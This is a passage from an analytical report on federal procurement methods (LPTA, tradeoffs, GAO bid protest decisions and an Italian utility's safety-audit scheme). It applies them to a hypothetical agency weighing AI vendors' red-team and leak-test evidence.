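The largest premium in the sample was for safety equipment. The Marine Corps paid 48 percent, or roughly $13.6 million, more than the next bidder's price for burn-resistant clothing for use in Iraq, which implies that the next bidder's price was about $28 million. Under the break-even formula with 40 points for price, the winner would have needed a 13-point lead on quality to offset that difference. Officials told GAO that the clothing was worth the money because it gave substantially greater protection against second- and third-degree burns.

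GAO gives no further explanation, but it probably helped that the Marine Corps was buying protection, so a garment that protected better was a better product. The benefits agency, by contrast, is buying summaries and letters, and its safety requirement limits how the assistant may fail. An official who thinks of safety as a restriction may be satisfied once a product meets the requirement.

The benefit was also easy to describe and compare, because evaluators could express the difference between the two products as burns that a wearer would or would not suffer. Birch can make a similar case with its test result, but Cedar would struggle to do so with its interpretability study.

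The danger was also familiar, because fire and explosions were injuring the American troops in Iraq who would wear the clothing. By contrast, a leak from a benefits system mainly harms claimants, who have no part in the source selection, and an agency that has never had a leak may doubt that one will happen.

This single purchase shows that officials can justify a very large premium for safety, but not how often they would. GAO does not describe the other premium above 20 percent. Congress later barred the Defense Department from using LPTA, where the cheapest acceptable offer wins, to buy this type of product. The 2016 ban covers personal protective equipment when poor quality or failure could cause combat casualties. The department's current LPTA bans also cover critical aviation parts, the engineering phase of major weapons programs, and auditing services, but not AI.

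### When every bidder gets top marks

The 2010 audit describes a program in which highly ranked non-price factors had almost no effect on awards. The Air Force's Contract Field Team program, with an estimated base value of $2.6 billion, pays companies to maintain and repair aircraft and other systems. Contractors competing for its orders tended to receive the highest rating on every non-price factor, so price was usually the only difference between them. Air Force officials told GAO that they were considering new factors.

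Past performance was the most common factor in the sample, but it seems especially likely to have had little effective weight. Navy officials said they often use it to tell bidders apart but find this hard, because contractors submit their best projects and the government often lacks data on their other projects.

AI vendors could produce the same result with safety evidence. A company that has commissioned five red-team exercises can submit the two most flattering reports. If its rivals do the same, evaluators will see only reassuring reports and may rate them all "Outstanding." An agency could ask for the reports from every exercise completed in the past year, or rely on a test it runs itself, as the benefits agency does.

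New products have little performance history. The Air Force issued its first Contract Field Team orders by LPTA because it had no performance data yet, and it planned to use tradeoffs once it did. An agency buying a recently released AI system would similarly have little past performance data, so it would rely more on technical evidence.

A safety factor also can't affect who wins if only one vendor bids. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2014) describes a $41.8 million Navy purchase of canisters for launching missiles from ships. The program office chose a tradeoff so that it could distinguish between vendors on technical and safety grounds. It held an industry day and sent the specifications to multiple vendors, but only the incumbent bid. In a smaller purchase, the Army Corps of Engineers chose a tradeoff to reward innovative designs for robots that would make explosives disposal safer, and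 it received three bids.

### How often agencies use LPTA

In its 2010 and 2014 audits, and again in *Defense Contracting* (2018) and *Federal Contracting* (2019), GAO estimated how often agencies used LPTA.

| Fiscal year | Competitive awards covered | Share using LPTA |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Defense contracts of $25 million or more | 26 percent |
| 2013 | Defense contracts of $25 million or more | 36 percent |
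| 2013 | Defense contracts between $1 million and $25 million | 45 percent |
| 2017 | Defense contracts and orders of $5 million or more | 26 percent |
| 2018 | Defense contracts and orders of $5 million or more | 25 percent |
| 2018 | Contracts and orders of $5 million or more at five civilian agencies | 7 percent |

The first two rows use the same threshold, and the rise between them is statistically significant. The rows for 2017 and 2018 cover smaller contracts, as well as orders that agencies placed under existing contracts, so they don't show that LPTA use fell after 2013.

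Budget pressure seems to have contributed to the rise. The Defense Department's annual contract spending fell from $380 billion to $310 billion between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, and several officials told GAO that their commands were paying more attention to LPTA as budgets declined. An Army contracting executive said the service had "dusted off" a neglected tool. In October 2012 the Naval Supply Systems Command began requiring a senior executive to review any purchase that ranked non-price factors above price. Budget pressure can therefore lead an agency to choose, before any bids arrive, a selection method that gives no credit for safety evidence.

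The reasons civilian agencies gave for their lower figure would often apply to AI. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, told GAO that they often want companies to propose a solution to a stated need, and so lack the detailed specifications that LPTA requires. The Department of Health and Human Services said most of its purchases are too complex for LPTA.

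LPTA was also uncommon in large defense contracts for information technology and support services. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017) identified 133 such contracts, each worth at least $10 million, that the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded in the six months to March 2017. Only nine used LPTA, one of them for software security testing.

In that purchase, the Army wanted a contractor to scan software code with government-approved tools and grade each vulnerability under government standards. Army officials saw no value in innovation at either task. Twelve companies submitted offers ranging from $800,177 to $46,680,003, a factor of 58, and the Army found the two lowest-priced offers technically unacceptable. The contracting officer thought the spread arose because bidders were inexperienced at writing proposals or misunderstood the work, while GAO saw it as a sign that the requirement might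 have been unclear to them. An agency that bought AI red-teaming this way would probably find it even harder to write minimum requirements that made offers comparable, because red-teaming depends more on the testers' skill and improvisation than a fairly standard code scan does.

### The legal conditions for LPTA

Section 813 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, as amended the following year, sets eight conditions for using LPTA at the Defense Department. Section 880 of the act for fiscal year 2019 sets six for civilian agencies. In its 2018 audit, GAO interviewed the officials responsible for 14 defense contracts and orders that used LPTA. The officials did not yet have to meet the conditions, but GAO counted how many had considered each one.

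| Condition for using LPTA | Applies to | Purchases where officials considered it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can describe its minimum requirements clearly, with measurable standards | All agencies | 14 of 14 |
| It would gain little or nothing from performance above the minimum | All agencies | 14 of 14 |
| Comparing the technical approaches takes little or no subjective judgment | All agencies | 12 of 14 |
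| Reviewing all the technical proposals is very unlikely to reveal other benefits | All agencies | 10 of 14 |
| The lowest price reflects full life-cycle costs, including operation and support | All agencies | 1 of 14 |
| The file contains a written justification | All agencies | 3 of 14 |
| Another method would bring little or no innovation or future technological advantage | Defense only | 14 of 14 |
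| Any goods are mainly expendable, nontechnical or short-lived | Defense only | 2 of 4 purchases of goods |

Two of the conditions, on shelf life and life-cycle cost, confused officials. A Marine Corps official who had bought general-use computers did not know whether computers due for replacement after five years had a short shelf life. An Air Force official who had bought BlackBerry licenses was unsure whether the shelf-life condition applied to licenses, and whether one year was short. Life-cycle cost confused more officials. Eight thought it did not apply to their purchases, three asked who was supposed to calculate it, and one thought the calculation should wait until the agency placed orders under the contract.

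The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), the memo that moved defense buyers to the overhauled Part 15, keeps all eight conditions and comes with guidance on these two. If it is unclear whether goods are expendable, nontechnical or short-lived, the office that needs them must establish that they are before the contracting officer can use LPTA. For services, the guidance treats the contract cost as the life-cycle cost, so that condition is easy to meet.

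### The benefits agency's assistant against the conditions

The six conditions in the FAR's *15.101-2 Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process* apply to the benefits agency because it is a civilian agency, and the overhauled text retains them. The first is that the agency must be able to describe its minimum requirements clearly and comprehensively. A requirement to withstand 950 of 1,000 attack prompts is clear but hardly comprehensive, because it covers only the kinds of attack that the agency thought of, and the agency also needs accurate medical summaries and appropriate letters. An agency would find this condition easier to meet when buying its third assistant than its first.

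The agency must also expect little or no value from performance above the minimum. An AI assistant that handles private records most clearly fails this condition. The agency would prefer Birch's 10 leaks per thousand attacks to Ash's 40. Raising the minimum to 990 attacks without a leak per thousand would leave little room for improvement above it, but the agency would have fewer offers to choose from.

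Comparing the proposals must take little or no subjective judgment. The agency's own test meets this condition because it produces a number, while a red-team report takes a great deal of interpretation. The agency could avoid this problem by not asking for reports, but it must also be highly confident that reading every technical proposal would reveal nothing else of value. It would be wrong to be that confident if Cedar's system includes a monitor that flags suspicious activity as it happens.

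The lowest price must reflect the total cost, including operation and support. On the earlier assumption of 2,000 real attacks and $25,000 per leak, Ash's assistant would leak 80 times, adding $2 million for a total cost of $10 million. Birch's would leak 20 times, adding $500,000 for a total of $9.7 million, so Birch would cost less overall despite its higher price. A contracting officer could object that cleaning up after leaks is not part of operating or supporting the software, and the regulation doesn't settle this. At the Defense Department, the new guidance would rule out the argument for anything classed as a service.

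The last condition for civilian agencies requires only a written justification. A defense agency would also have to find that any other method would bring at most minimal innovation or future technological advantage, which is difficult to argue because AI changes so fast. A civilian agency would therefore find it hard to write an honest justification for buying this assistant through LPTA, and a defense agency would find it even harder.

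### Whether a software license is a service

Sections 813 and 880 also tell agencies to avoid LPTA "to the maximum extent practicable" when a purchase is predominantly for certain services, including IT services, cybersecurity services and other knowledge-based professional services. An AI assistant that the vendor connects to agency records, hosts and regularly updates would normally count as an IT service. A purchase of 2,000 licenses for a standard AI product is less certain to count as one.

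The final rule for civilian agencies, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021), does not define IT services. One commenter objected that the proposed rule would keep agencies from using LPTA for many IT products that suit it. Officials replied that the statute does not define the term either, and that agencies may still use LPTA to buy IT supplies other than telecommunications devices. They also left GSA to deal separately with its Federal Supply Schedules, which are standing contracts from which agencies place orders.

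GAO counted the Air Force's BlackBerry licenses as a product. If contracting officers treat AI licenses the same way, the instruction to avoid LPTA for IT services won't cover them. The six civilian conditions would still apply. For the Defense Department to use LPTA, the license would also have to be expendable, nontechnical or short-lived, and a one-year license might qualify as short-lived. The department's current wording also leaves unclear whether LPTA can be used for services. Read literally, it allows LPTA only for goods of that kind, but the accompanying guidance explains how to calculate life-cycle costs for services.

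The instruction is not a ban, even for services on the list. Four of the 14 purchases in the 2018 audit were for such services, including a $21.6 million Air Force order that covered network management and cybersecurity. Officials said they had been contracting for this work for more than 15 years, understood it well, and were choosing among companies that had already qualified. Agencies may say the same of AI assistants once they have bought several.

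Vendors can challenge a solicitation's selection method before they bid. Inserso Corporation protested the Air Force's use of lowest-price technically acceptable (LPTA) selection in a solicitation for IT and cybersecurity services, and the Air Force withdrew the solicitation, according to PubKGroup's *Protester Convinces DoD to Back Down on Use of LPTA*. An AI vendor that has spent heavily on testing would have good reason to file a similar protest before price alone decides the award.

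### Compliance and results

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Lowest Price Technically Acceptable Contract Awards* (2025) examined 29 contracts awarded using LPTA. Nine files lacked the required justification, and the auditors concluded that LPTA should not have been used for four of the contracts. The sample was not random, so these figures don't give a failure rate for the whole department.

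In one of the nine files, the Defense Health Agency had paid $1.1 million for the installation and support of a case management tool, a purchase similar to the benefits agency's. Contracting staff said they had not carried out a normal source selection because they had received only one proposal. The auditors replied that staff should prepare the justification before asking for proposals, when nobody knows how many will arrive.

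In another case, a $295 million Navy contract for ship repairs, officials had planned a tradeoff but switched to LPTA, citing limited docking space, time, and a lower risk of protest. None of these reasons justifies using LPTA if a purchase fails the legal conditions. The contractor assigned too few workers, which affected key milestones. The Navy modified the contract 41 times, and 10 of those modifications added work. Some of the additions might have been necessary under any selection method, because the Navy had not fully defined the job at the start.

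The Navy had used a tradeoff to buy similar work on a different ship at about the same time and under the same acquisition plan. Comparing the two repairs would be one of the few direct tests of whether paying for quality leads to better results, but the Inspector General did not report how the second repair went.

Nobody appears to have made that comparison on a larger scale. In 2010, defense officials told GAO that they did not track whether the choice of method was related to a contractor's success, and pointed out that many other things affect the result. Citing concerns raised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the Inspector General warned that LPTA may sacrifice long-term value for short-term savings, but gave no figures on how contracts performed under each method.

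The available records do not allow a reliable comparison. The federal procurement database began recording the selection method only in 2020, and defense staff have often entered it incorrectly. Of 78 contract actions marked as LPTA, the Inspector General found that 24 had used another method. Even a correct label can be misleading, as with one Air Force arrangement that had a ceiling of $46 billion. It was officially LPTA, but the solicitation required every bidder to enter a price of exactly $1,000, so price could not affect the result.

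Even with accurate records, it would be hard to compare the results of LPTA and tradeoffs, because agencies tend to choose LPTA for simple purchases and tradeoffs for uncertain ones. Tradeoff contracts might run into trouble more often even if the tradeoffs improved them. The audits also have no separate category for the highest technically rated method. GAO recorded what officials expected to gain from paying premiums, but not what they got. For example, the audit does not report whether the extra $13.6 million for burn-resistant clothing reduced injuries.

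## What bid protest decisions require

A losing bidder that thinks an agency chose wrongly can file a bid protest with the agency, with GAO or with the US Court of Federal Claims. GAO publishes many of its decisions, which show what officials must write down before they pay extra for a better offer.

GAO's lawyers read the agency's file and ask whether the evaluation was reasonable, whether it followed the factors in the solicitation, and whether the official documented the choice well enough for an outsider to follow it. They do not score the offers again, so a bidder cannot win just by disagreeing with the evaluators. The bidder must also show prejudice, meaning a reasonable possibility that it lost the award because of the error. GAO sustains the protest if it agrees with the bidder and denies it if not.

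A company can win a protest and not get the contract. GAO typically recommends that the agency compare the offers again, and the agency may reach the same result with better reasons. If the benefits agency overlooked Birch's red-team report, a successful protest would lead the agency to read it, but Ash could still win.

### A premium has to buy something specific

In GAO's *Alpha Omega Integration, LLC* (2021), the Agriculture Department was choosing between two companies to maintain its business software. Both had the same rating on every non-price factor. The department chose Synergy at a premium of $586,212, about half a percent on bids of over $100 million. Its evaluators wrote that the money bought "incredible value" and praised Synergy's "unique innovative processes," but they did not describe the processes or compare them with Alpha Omega's. GAO sustained the protest because the department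 had not documented what the government would get for the extra money.

GAO upheld a far larger premium in *Countywide Transportation* (2013). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) needed a company to drive patients to a medical center in the Bronx and three clinics. Countywide, which already did the work, bid $80,752. Virgo won with a bid of $139,416, a 72.6% premium according to SmallGovCon's *Agency Pays 72.6% Price Premium; GAO Upholds Award*. The VA official admitted that Virgo cost significantly more, but noted that it had explained how it maintained its vehicles, how it disciplined staff and how often it tested for drugs. Countywide had not adequately explained how it would manage trips once the VA requested them, and it was vague about inspections and quality controls. The official concluded that choosing Countywide would be too great a risk to patients.

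Most of those reasons concern precautions, so Countywide is a useful example for a company selling safety. The contract was small, though, and price counted for only 15 percent of the evaluation, which GAO mentioned when it denied the protest. Virgo also led by a wide margin, with 28.03 points out of 30 to Countywide's 23.23. Oddly, the evaluators gave both companies full marks on price. If they had scored price in proportion to the lowest bid, Virgo would have lost 1.9 points and still won.

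In *Deloitte Consulting LLP* (2021), GAO denied a protest of an award made at a premium of about 91 percent. The Transportation Security Administration wanted consultants under an agreement worth an estimated $350 million, and it compared prices on a sample task, for which Deloitte proposed $867,064 and Grant Thornton $1,653,118. The agency official's memo favored Grant Thornton in fairly general terms, but it drew on evaluators' reports that identified specific problems with Deloitte's offer. For example, Deloitte had not explained how it would recognize an underperforming employee, and its estimate of staff hours looked low for the work it proposed.

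Price was the least important of five factors in that competition. SmallGovCon's *Agency Reasonably Accepted Awardee's 91% Price Premium, GAO Says* argues that the result would almost certainly have been the same if price had counted as much as the other four factors combined, though this is a lawyer's prediction rather than a holding.

The Air Force lost a bid protest when it tried to justify several price premiums at once. GAO's *KPMG LLP* (2022) concerns seven contracts for data and AI support. KPMG had a "Good" rating and the lowest price of any eligible bidder, while all seven winners had "Outstanding" ratings. Prices were sums of hourly rates, and the winners' totals were 7 percent (Octo) to 118 percent (AT&T, at $22,377 to KPMG's $10,244) higher than KPMG's. The official used the same explanation for all seven, writing that the winners' strengths were "worth paying additional costs"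 because they reduced risk.

KPMG won because the official had not compared the winners' strengths with what KPMG offered. According to PubKGroup, GAO regarded the statement about price as lip service. KPMG failed to overturn its own technical rating or the finding that the winners' prices were reasonable.

### Ratings cannot do the comparing

GAO's *Qbase, LLC; Perspecta Enterprise Solutions, LLC; and Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation* (2020) arose from a Justice Department IT support program worth an estimated $4.5 billion. The department gave contracts to five companies with an overall technical rating of "Very Good" and to two rated "Satisfactory." One of those two, MetroStar, had an evaluated price of $287 million. Perspecta, Qbase and Northrop were also rated "Satisfactory" overall and had lower prices. The department preferred MetroStar because it had earned a "Very Good" on one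 of two sample tasks, and the other three had not.

GAO objected that the department had compared labels instead of the work behind them and had given price almost no role. An agency may rank price last, but it must still consider it meaningfully in a tradeoff. Officials had called the bidders' prices "substantially equal" although the highest was $120 million above the lowest.

MetroStar's evaluated price was 72 percent above Qbase's, almost exactly the premium upheld in Countywide. The Justice Department lost because it never made a proper comparison, though Qbase might have lost such a comparison because it had a "Marginal" rating on one sample task.

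GAO sustained two protests in which agencies had not justified passing over a cheaper offer. *Is The Higher Price Justified?* (Simmons, 2012) describes a solar power purchase in which the official compared only the three highest-scoring offers and ignored a cheaper acceptable one. In the other case, the Transportation Department chose a more expensive offer without documenting a tradeoff (GAO, 2016).

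The rule against relying on labels can help a bidder with unusually good safety evidence. If Birch and Cedar are both rated "Outstanding," an official may prefer Cedar but must explain in writing what its extra testing adds and why it is worth the price. If the agency had announced that it would use the highest technically rated method, the official wouldn't have to explain why the testing is worth the price. The agency can't switch to that method after bids arrive without amending the solicitation and letting bidders respond.

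### Officials may also decline to pay

Even when a solicitation ranks quality above price, an agency may choose a cheaper, lower-rated offer if it reasonably concludes that the better one isn't worth the premium, as GAO repeated in 2026. In one recent competition GAO described, Booz Allen Hamilton's technical rating was "Outstanding" and Deloitte's was "Acceptable." The official acknowledged that Booz Allen's advantages were considerable but declined to pay 89 percent more for them.

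The official must also explain a decision not to pay more for a higher-rated offer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency passed over such an offer from OGSystems, and PubKGroup reports that GAO sustained the first protest because the agency had discounted the offer's benefits without adequate explanation. The agency evaluated again and still declined to pay the 25 percent premium. This time GAO accepted its reasons.

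No fixed percentage separates an acceptable premium from an excessive one. *What Actually Drives Best-Value Decisions* (Patel and Berman, 2026), written for SMA, a consultancy that sells advice on pricing bids, examines 38 protest decisions from 2012 to 2026. In these cases, agencies accepted one premium near 14 percent, rejected another near 14 percent, and accepted one above 40 percent. The sample includes only awards that a loser challenged and for which GAO disclosed prices, and Patel and Berman acknowledge that it can't show how often agencies pay a premium. The overlap also doesn't justify their conclusion that the size of a premium doesn't drive the decision. Accepted and rejected premiums can overlap even if officials become less willing to pay as the price rises, and GAO's 2010 audit found that pattern.

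### Evidence the solicitation did not ask for

GAO's *TechGlobal, Inc* (2026) shows when an official may give a bidder credit for good safety evidence that the agency never requested. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) wanted IT support for the office that makes the nation's nautical charts. Its solicitation did not mention AI, but Reston Consulting Group (RCG) proposed using Google's Gemini to keep help desk procedures up to date. TechGlobal bid $4.2 million and RCG bid $4.9 million, about 16 percent more. NOAA chose RCG, citing its use of Gemini and its detailed plan for updating the office's cloud strategy.

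TechGlobal protested that NOAA had rewarded something it never asked for. GAO allows an agency to weigh an unstated consideration if it falls logically within the stated factors and has a "clear nexus" to them. NOAA's evaluation of RCG met that test because the solicitation required the contractor to develop and maintain help desk procedures, and NOAA had credited Gemini for helping with that task.

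TechGlobal also pointed out that NOAA had promised not to pay a significantly higher price for a slightly better service. GAO replied that an agency may focus on a particular difference between proposals, especially when technical merit outranks price, and it saw no reason to question NOAA's view that these two differences mattered. Updating procedures was a small part of one of the eight areas that NOAA evaluated. A minor safety factor could therefore decide an award if the bidders really differ on it and the official explains why it matters.

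For the benefits agency, a report on attempts to extract claimants' records is clearly related to the requirement to keep those records separate. A general study of deception in language models would be less closely related, unless Cedar could show that the study improves this assistant. A company's donations to AI safety research would probably be unrelated to the requirement.

An agency may give a proposal extra credit but does not have to. TechGlobal promised to keep all qualified staff who already did the work, and it had signed commitment letters from employees. NOAA still gave it no extra credit, and GAO did not overturn that judgment. An agency could likewise read Birch's red-team report and reasonably conclude that it shows nothing beyond what the solicitation requires.

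A safety requirement in the work statement is less useful to a protester if it is not also an evaluation factor. Countywide complained that Virgo's proposal didn't meet the VA's vehicle inspection rules. GAO replied that inspections were not part of a stated evaluation factor and concerned only Virgo's general fitness to do the job, which GAO generally does not review once a contracting officer has approved a company.

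When an agency makes a safety document a condition of bidding, it must enforce that condition. GAO (2025), in its annual report to Congress, describes an Air Force purchase of satellite terminals that had to be certified before companies submitted bids. The Air Force confirmed this requirement when a company asked about it. ATP offered a certified terminal for $300 million, but the Air Force chose iGov, which bid $180 million for a terminal it would have to modify and recertify after the award.

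GAO sustained the protest by ATP, which said it would have offered a different and more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. But iGov was already at work, and the Air Force refused to reopen the competition, citing cost, delay and national security. It agreed to pay only ATP's protest costs. The Air Force was the only agency GAO reported that year for failing to follow its recommendations. An AI company that finishes expensive red-teaming before a bid deadline runs a similar risk if the agency later accepts a rival's promise to red-team after the award.

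Small problems with a document are easier to fix. In the Justice Department competition, Booz Allen submitted a quality certificate issued in the name of one of its program offices. GAO let the department ask whether the certificate covered the quality system Booz Allen would use on the contract. If a red-team report doesn't clearly identify the product tested, an agency could presumably ask whether it covers the product being offered, but the bidder could not respond with a new report.

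### Two rationales for the same award

Suppose Birch had bid $8.96 million, exactly 12 percent more than Ash's $8 million. The two companies are equal on technical approach and past performance, but Birch has an "Outstanding" rating on safety and security and Ash has a "Good." The official wants to choose Birch. This explanation would probably fail:

> Birch earned an Outstanding rating for safety and security, and Ash a Good. Birch's extensive red-teaming shows a deep commitment to responsible AI and greatly reduces the agency's risk. Its superior approach is well worth a 12 percent premium.

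This one would probably survive:

> I see no meaningful difference between Ash and Birch on technical approach or past performance. They differ on safety and security, where we said we would assess how well each assistant keeps one claimant's records from another. In our test of 1,000 attack prompts, Ash's assistant leaked records 40 times and Birch's leaked them 10 times. Birch also hired outside testers, who found six ways to extract records from the finished assistant. Birch fixed five, and the testers confirmed the fixes. The sixth requires a supervisor's password, and I accept that risk. Ash's system card covers only the underlying model, so we know less about how its product might fail. Ash's offer is acceptable and would save us $960,000. We expect about 2,000 real attacks during the contract, so Birch should prevent about 60 leaks. Each leak would cost us about $25,000 to investigate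 and fix, and would expose someone's medical history. I conclude that Birch's advantage is worth the higher price.

The short version has the same fault as the Air Force's explanation in KPMG. It omits what the testers found and what Ash lacks, so it would fit any two bidders and any premium. The phrase "responsible AI" could also prompt a protest that the official applied a factor that wasn't in the solicitation.

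The longer version compares both companies on a stated requirement and includes what the agency would save by choosing Ash. It mentions the flaw that Birch left unresolved, so a protester could not easily claim the official overlooked it. It also gives neither company credit for early delivery, which was not an evaluation factor.

The estimate of 60 leaks is optional. Including it strengthens the argument if the agency can support the number, but it also gives Ash's lawyers something to attack. The Air Force's calculation of a "14.7 percent" technical advantage, which Edwards and Nash criticized, shows how a weak number can undermine the justification for a tradeoff.

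Agencies can add some detail after a protest is filed. NOAA's lead evaluator explained in a later declaration why up-to-date procedures mattered, and GAO accepted the explanation because the original report had already linked Gemini to that task. An official who had recorded Birch's leak count could probably elaborate on the harm from a leak, but one who had written only "exceptional value" would have nothing to elaborate on.

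GAO would be unlikely to investigate whether the 1,000 prompts resembled real attacks, unless Ash showed that relying on them was unreasonable. An official's decision can therefore survive a protest when it rests on a mediocre test but is explained specifically, and a sound decision can fail because the official explained it badly. This favors evidence that is easy to put into words. The official would struggle to defend the value of Cedar's interpretability study as "deeper understanding," but would have an easier time if they could write that the study led to a monitor that caught four of the leaks in the agency's test.

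### Protests that involve AI

No published protest decision appears to have depended on a bidder's AI safety testing, red-teaming or responsible-AI record. Some disputes come close. PubKGroup describes an Army competition in which NCI proposed a software tool called EMPOWER to save labor. Evaluators worried that NCI would have too few staff if the savings did not materialize, and that it had not explained how the tool would fit the Army's IT security rules. GAO found that these were different concerns, so the Army could count both against NCI.

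In a 2026 case described by GAO, evaluators saw "significant risk" in Praescient's technical approach because it relied on general descriptions and did not address the agency's data and existing models. A bidder that submits only a system card for a commercial model could face the same criticism.

Other protests concern the agency's own use of AI. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) mentions a company that accused an agency of letting AI replace its evaluators, then dropped the argument. Smalley's *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that a $450 million Army award rested on "a classic AI hallucination." Smalley works for Seekr, which sells AI to the military. Neither dispute was about the safety of a bidder's product.

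The lack of decisions may mean that safety evidence has rarely affected an award. It may also mean that agencies settled some disputes before GAO ruled, because they can voluntarily reopen an award without giving their reasons.

### Does fear of protest favor the cheaper bid?

Officials might avoid paying for quality because they expect the losing bidder to protest. In at least one case, the Navy switched its ship repair contract to lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) partly to reduce the risk of protest.

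An official facing a protest has a good chance of having to redo some of the work, even though GAO seldom rules against the agency. According to its annual report, GAO decided 380 cases on the merits in fiscal year 2025 and sustained 53 of them, or 14 percent. But its "effectiveness rate," which also counts cases where the agency voluntarily took corrective action, was 52 percent.

Corrective action can also be slow and expensive. In GAO's *Abacus Technology Corporation* (2026), the Air Force took so long to act on valid objections to its price evaluation and its tradeoff that GAO recommended it pay the protester's costs on those issues.

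These figures do not show that paying a premium is riskier than declining one, because GAO doesn't report how many protests challenge a more expensive winner. Its most common reasons for sustaining protests in 2025 were unreasonable technical evaluations, unreasonable cost or price evaluations, and unreasonable rejections of proposals. An official who focuses on price can get the price evaluation wrong, and the bidder with the better offer can protest, as OGSystems did. In another case, Highlight's offer was rated better than the winner's and cost about 26 percent more. After an earlier protest, the General Services Administration canceled the order and decided again, but it chose the same company. Highlight protested that decision, and GAO upheld it in May 2026.

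Fear of protest could have more influence before bids arrive. Under LPTA, an agency has no tradeoff to explain, and if it leaves out a safety factor, it has one fewer rating to defend. Simplifying the competition this way doesn't remove the risk entirely, since a vendor can protest the choice of LPTA itself, as Inserso did. Nobody has measured how often officials simplify competitions to avoid protests.

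Protests filed with GAO have fallen 39 percent since 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*, although SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes an increase at the Court of Federal Claims. The 2026 defense authorization act added a "loser pays" provision, which penalizes unsuccessful protesters in some circumstances. Lawyers at Covington & Burling argue in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that GAO's figures show no wave of frivolous protests to justify the provision. Their firm has an interest in the question, but a 52 percent effectiveness rate supports their argument.

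Losing bidders may soon be able to learn more easily why they lost. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes a rule proposed in June that would give a redacted copy of the award decision to any company that protests to the agency and requests an independent review. Only the Defense Department now has to release these documents, mainly for its larger contracts. Under the proposed rule, a bidder on a civilian contract, such as Birch, could see whether the official had weighed its red-team report or ignored it. The document would also help Birch meet GAO's requirement that protesters make credible, supported allegations at the outset, which is hard for a company that knows little more than the winner's name and price.

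## What field and laboratory studies found

Economists have measured whether bidders improve when a buyer scores quality and what the improvement costs, which bid protest decisions don't show. Most of their studies were of construction purchasing. Legal scholars have tested how officials rate bids when they can see the prices. None of these studies involved AI.

### Safety audits at an Italian utility

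Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in and around Rome. It hires contractors to maintain its electricity grid and used to choose them on price alone. In 2007, after fatal accidents on these jobs, Acea replaced its inspectors' written memos with a checklist of 136 safety and quality items. The items ranged from the condition of machinery to workers' legal status, and inspectors marked each one as pass, fail or impossible to check.

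Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) describe the scheme, which they helped to design, in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*. The new audits began in October 2007. That December, Acea told its contractors that it would use the results to award future contracts. In four more meetings over the next 13 months, it showed firms how a better record would help them win. It also told each firm its own score privately and published the spread of scores across all firms.

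Under the new rule, price counted for 75 percent of the score and a "reputation index" for 25 percent. The index was the weighted share of items a firm had passed in the previous 12 months, with the heaviest weights mostly on safety items. Acea chose the sites to inspect at random every week. To limit corruption, it also picked each three-person team at random from about a dozen engineers. A firm with fewer than seven audits received the average index of the bidders in that auction, so newcomers could still compete.

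In a later version of *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) analyze 8,974 audits of 73 contractors over ten years. Before the December announcement, contractors passed about 25 percent of the items inspectors checked. They passed more than 80 percent by the first scored auction, and about 90 percent after that. The table gives the pass rates for five of the twelve categories.

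| Category | Before the announcement | After it, with awards still on price alone | While Acea scored the index | After Acea stopped scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Work site regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

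Most of the improvement therefore came before the index had affected any awards. Contractors were preparing selectively for a rule they expected to face. Before the announcement, they were more likely to fail the heavily weighted items than the others, but afterward they were more likely to pass them. They also did better on items that engineers thought a firm could fix within a month at little cost, such as helmets and warning signs.

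Only Acea ran these audits, so the pass rates have no comparison group, and the period before the announcement lasted only about two months. Blackouts were not part of the index, so they provide a separate check. They became fewer and shorter at Acea relative to other Italian utilities. Leaks in Acea's water network, where it had not changed how it chose contractors, did not improve in the same way. Contractors therefore don't seem to have passed the audits by neglecting the rest of the job, which is the danger in Holmström and Milgrom's model, although blackout figures would not reveal every kind of neglect.

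### Why the utility did not pay more

Contractors bid a percentage discount from a maximum price that Acea published. Compared with other Italian buyers of similar work, Acea received discounts 6 to 7 percentage points larger in the period after the announcement. Firms probably wanted more contracts then because Acea could audit only firms with work under way. Once most firms had good scores, discounts returned to roughly their earlier level. Overall, Decarolis and colleagues found no significant change in price.

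On the most pessimistic reading of the data, the scheme cost Acea an extra €2.2 million a year. Andreyanov and colleagues put the benefits at €6.6 million a year from shorter blackouts and €3.5 million to €5.3 million from fewer deaths. The estimate for deaths is much less certain because it relies on a rule of thumb from industrial safety that there is one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses.

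The large rise in quality without a higher price is odd, since firms normally have to recover what they spend on quality. The 2023 version attributes it to the firms differing in quality as well as in cost. In a price-only auction, an efficient firm with a poor safety record can beat a more careful, costlier rival and keep a comfortable profit. Scoring safety narrows the efficient firm's advantage, so it has to cut its margin.

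To test this idea, the researchers simulated 34 of the scored auctions as if price alone had counted. The winner's costs were 71.6 percent of the maximum price with scoring and 71.1 percent without it, so the index must sometimes have given the contract to a firm with higher costs and a better record. The winner's profit was about 12 percent lower with scoring. The two effects nearly canceled out, and the difference in what Acea paid was too small to distinguish from chance.

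The index could change the winner only when bids were fairly close. Bidders in these auctions scored between 76 and 100, and Acea's formula treated three index points as equal to one percentage point of discount. The largest possible gap, 24 points, could therefore offset a difference of 8 percentage points in discount. The index's effective weight was again well below the stated 25 percent, partly because the weaker firms had already improved in response to the scheme.

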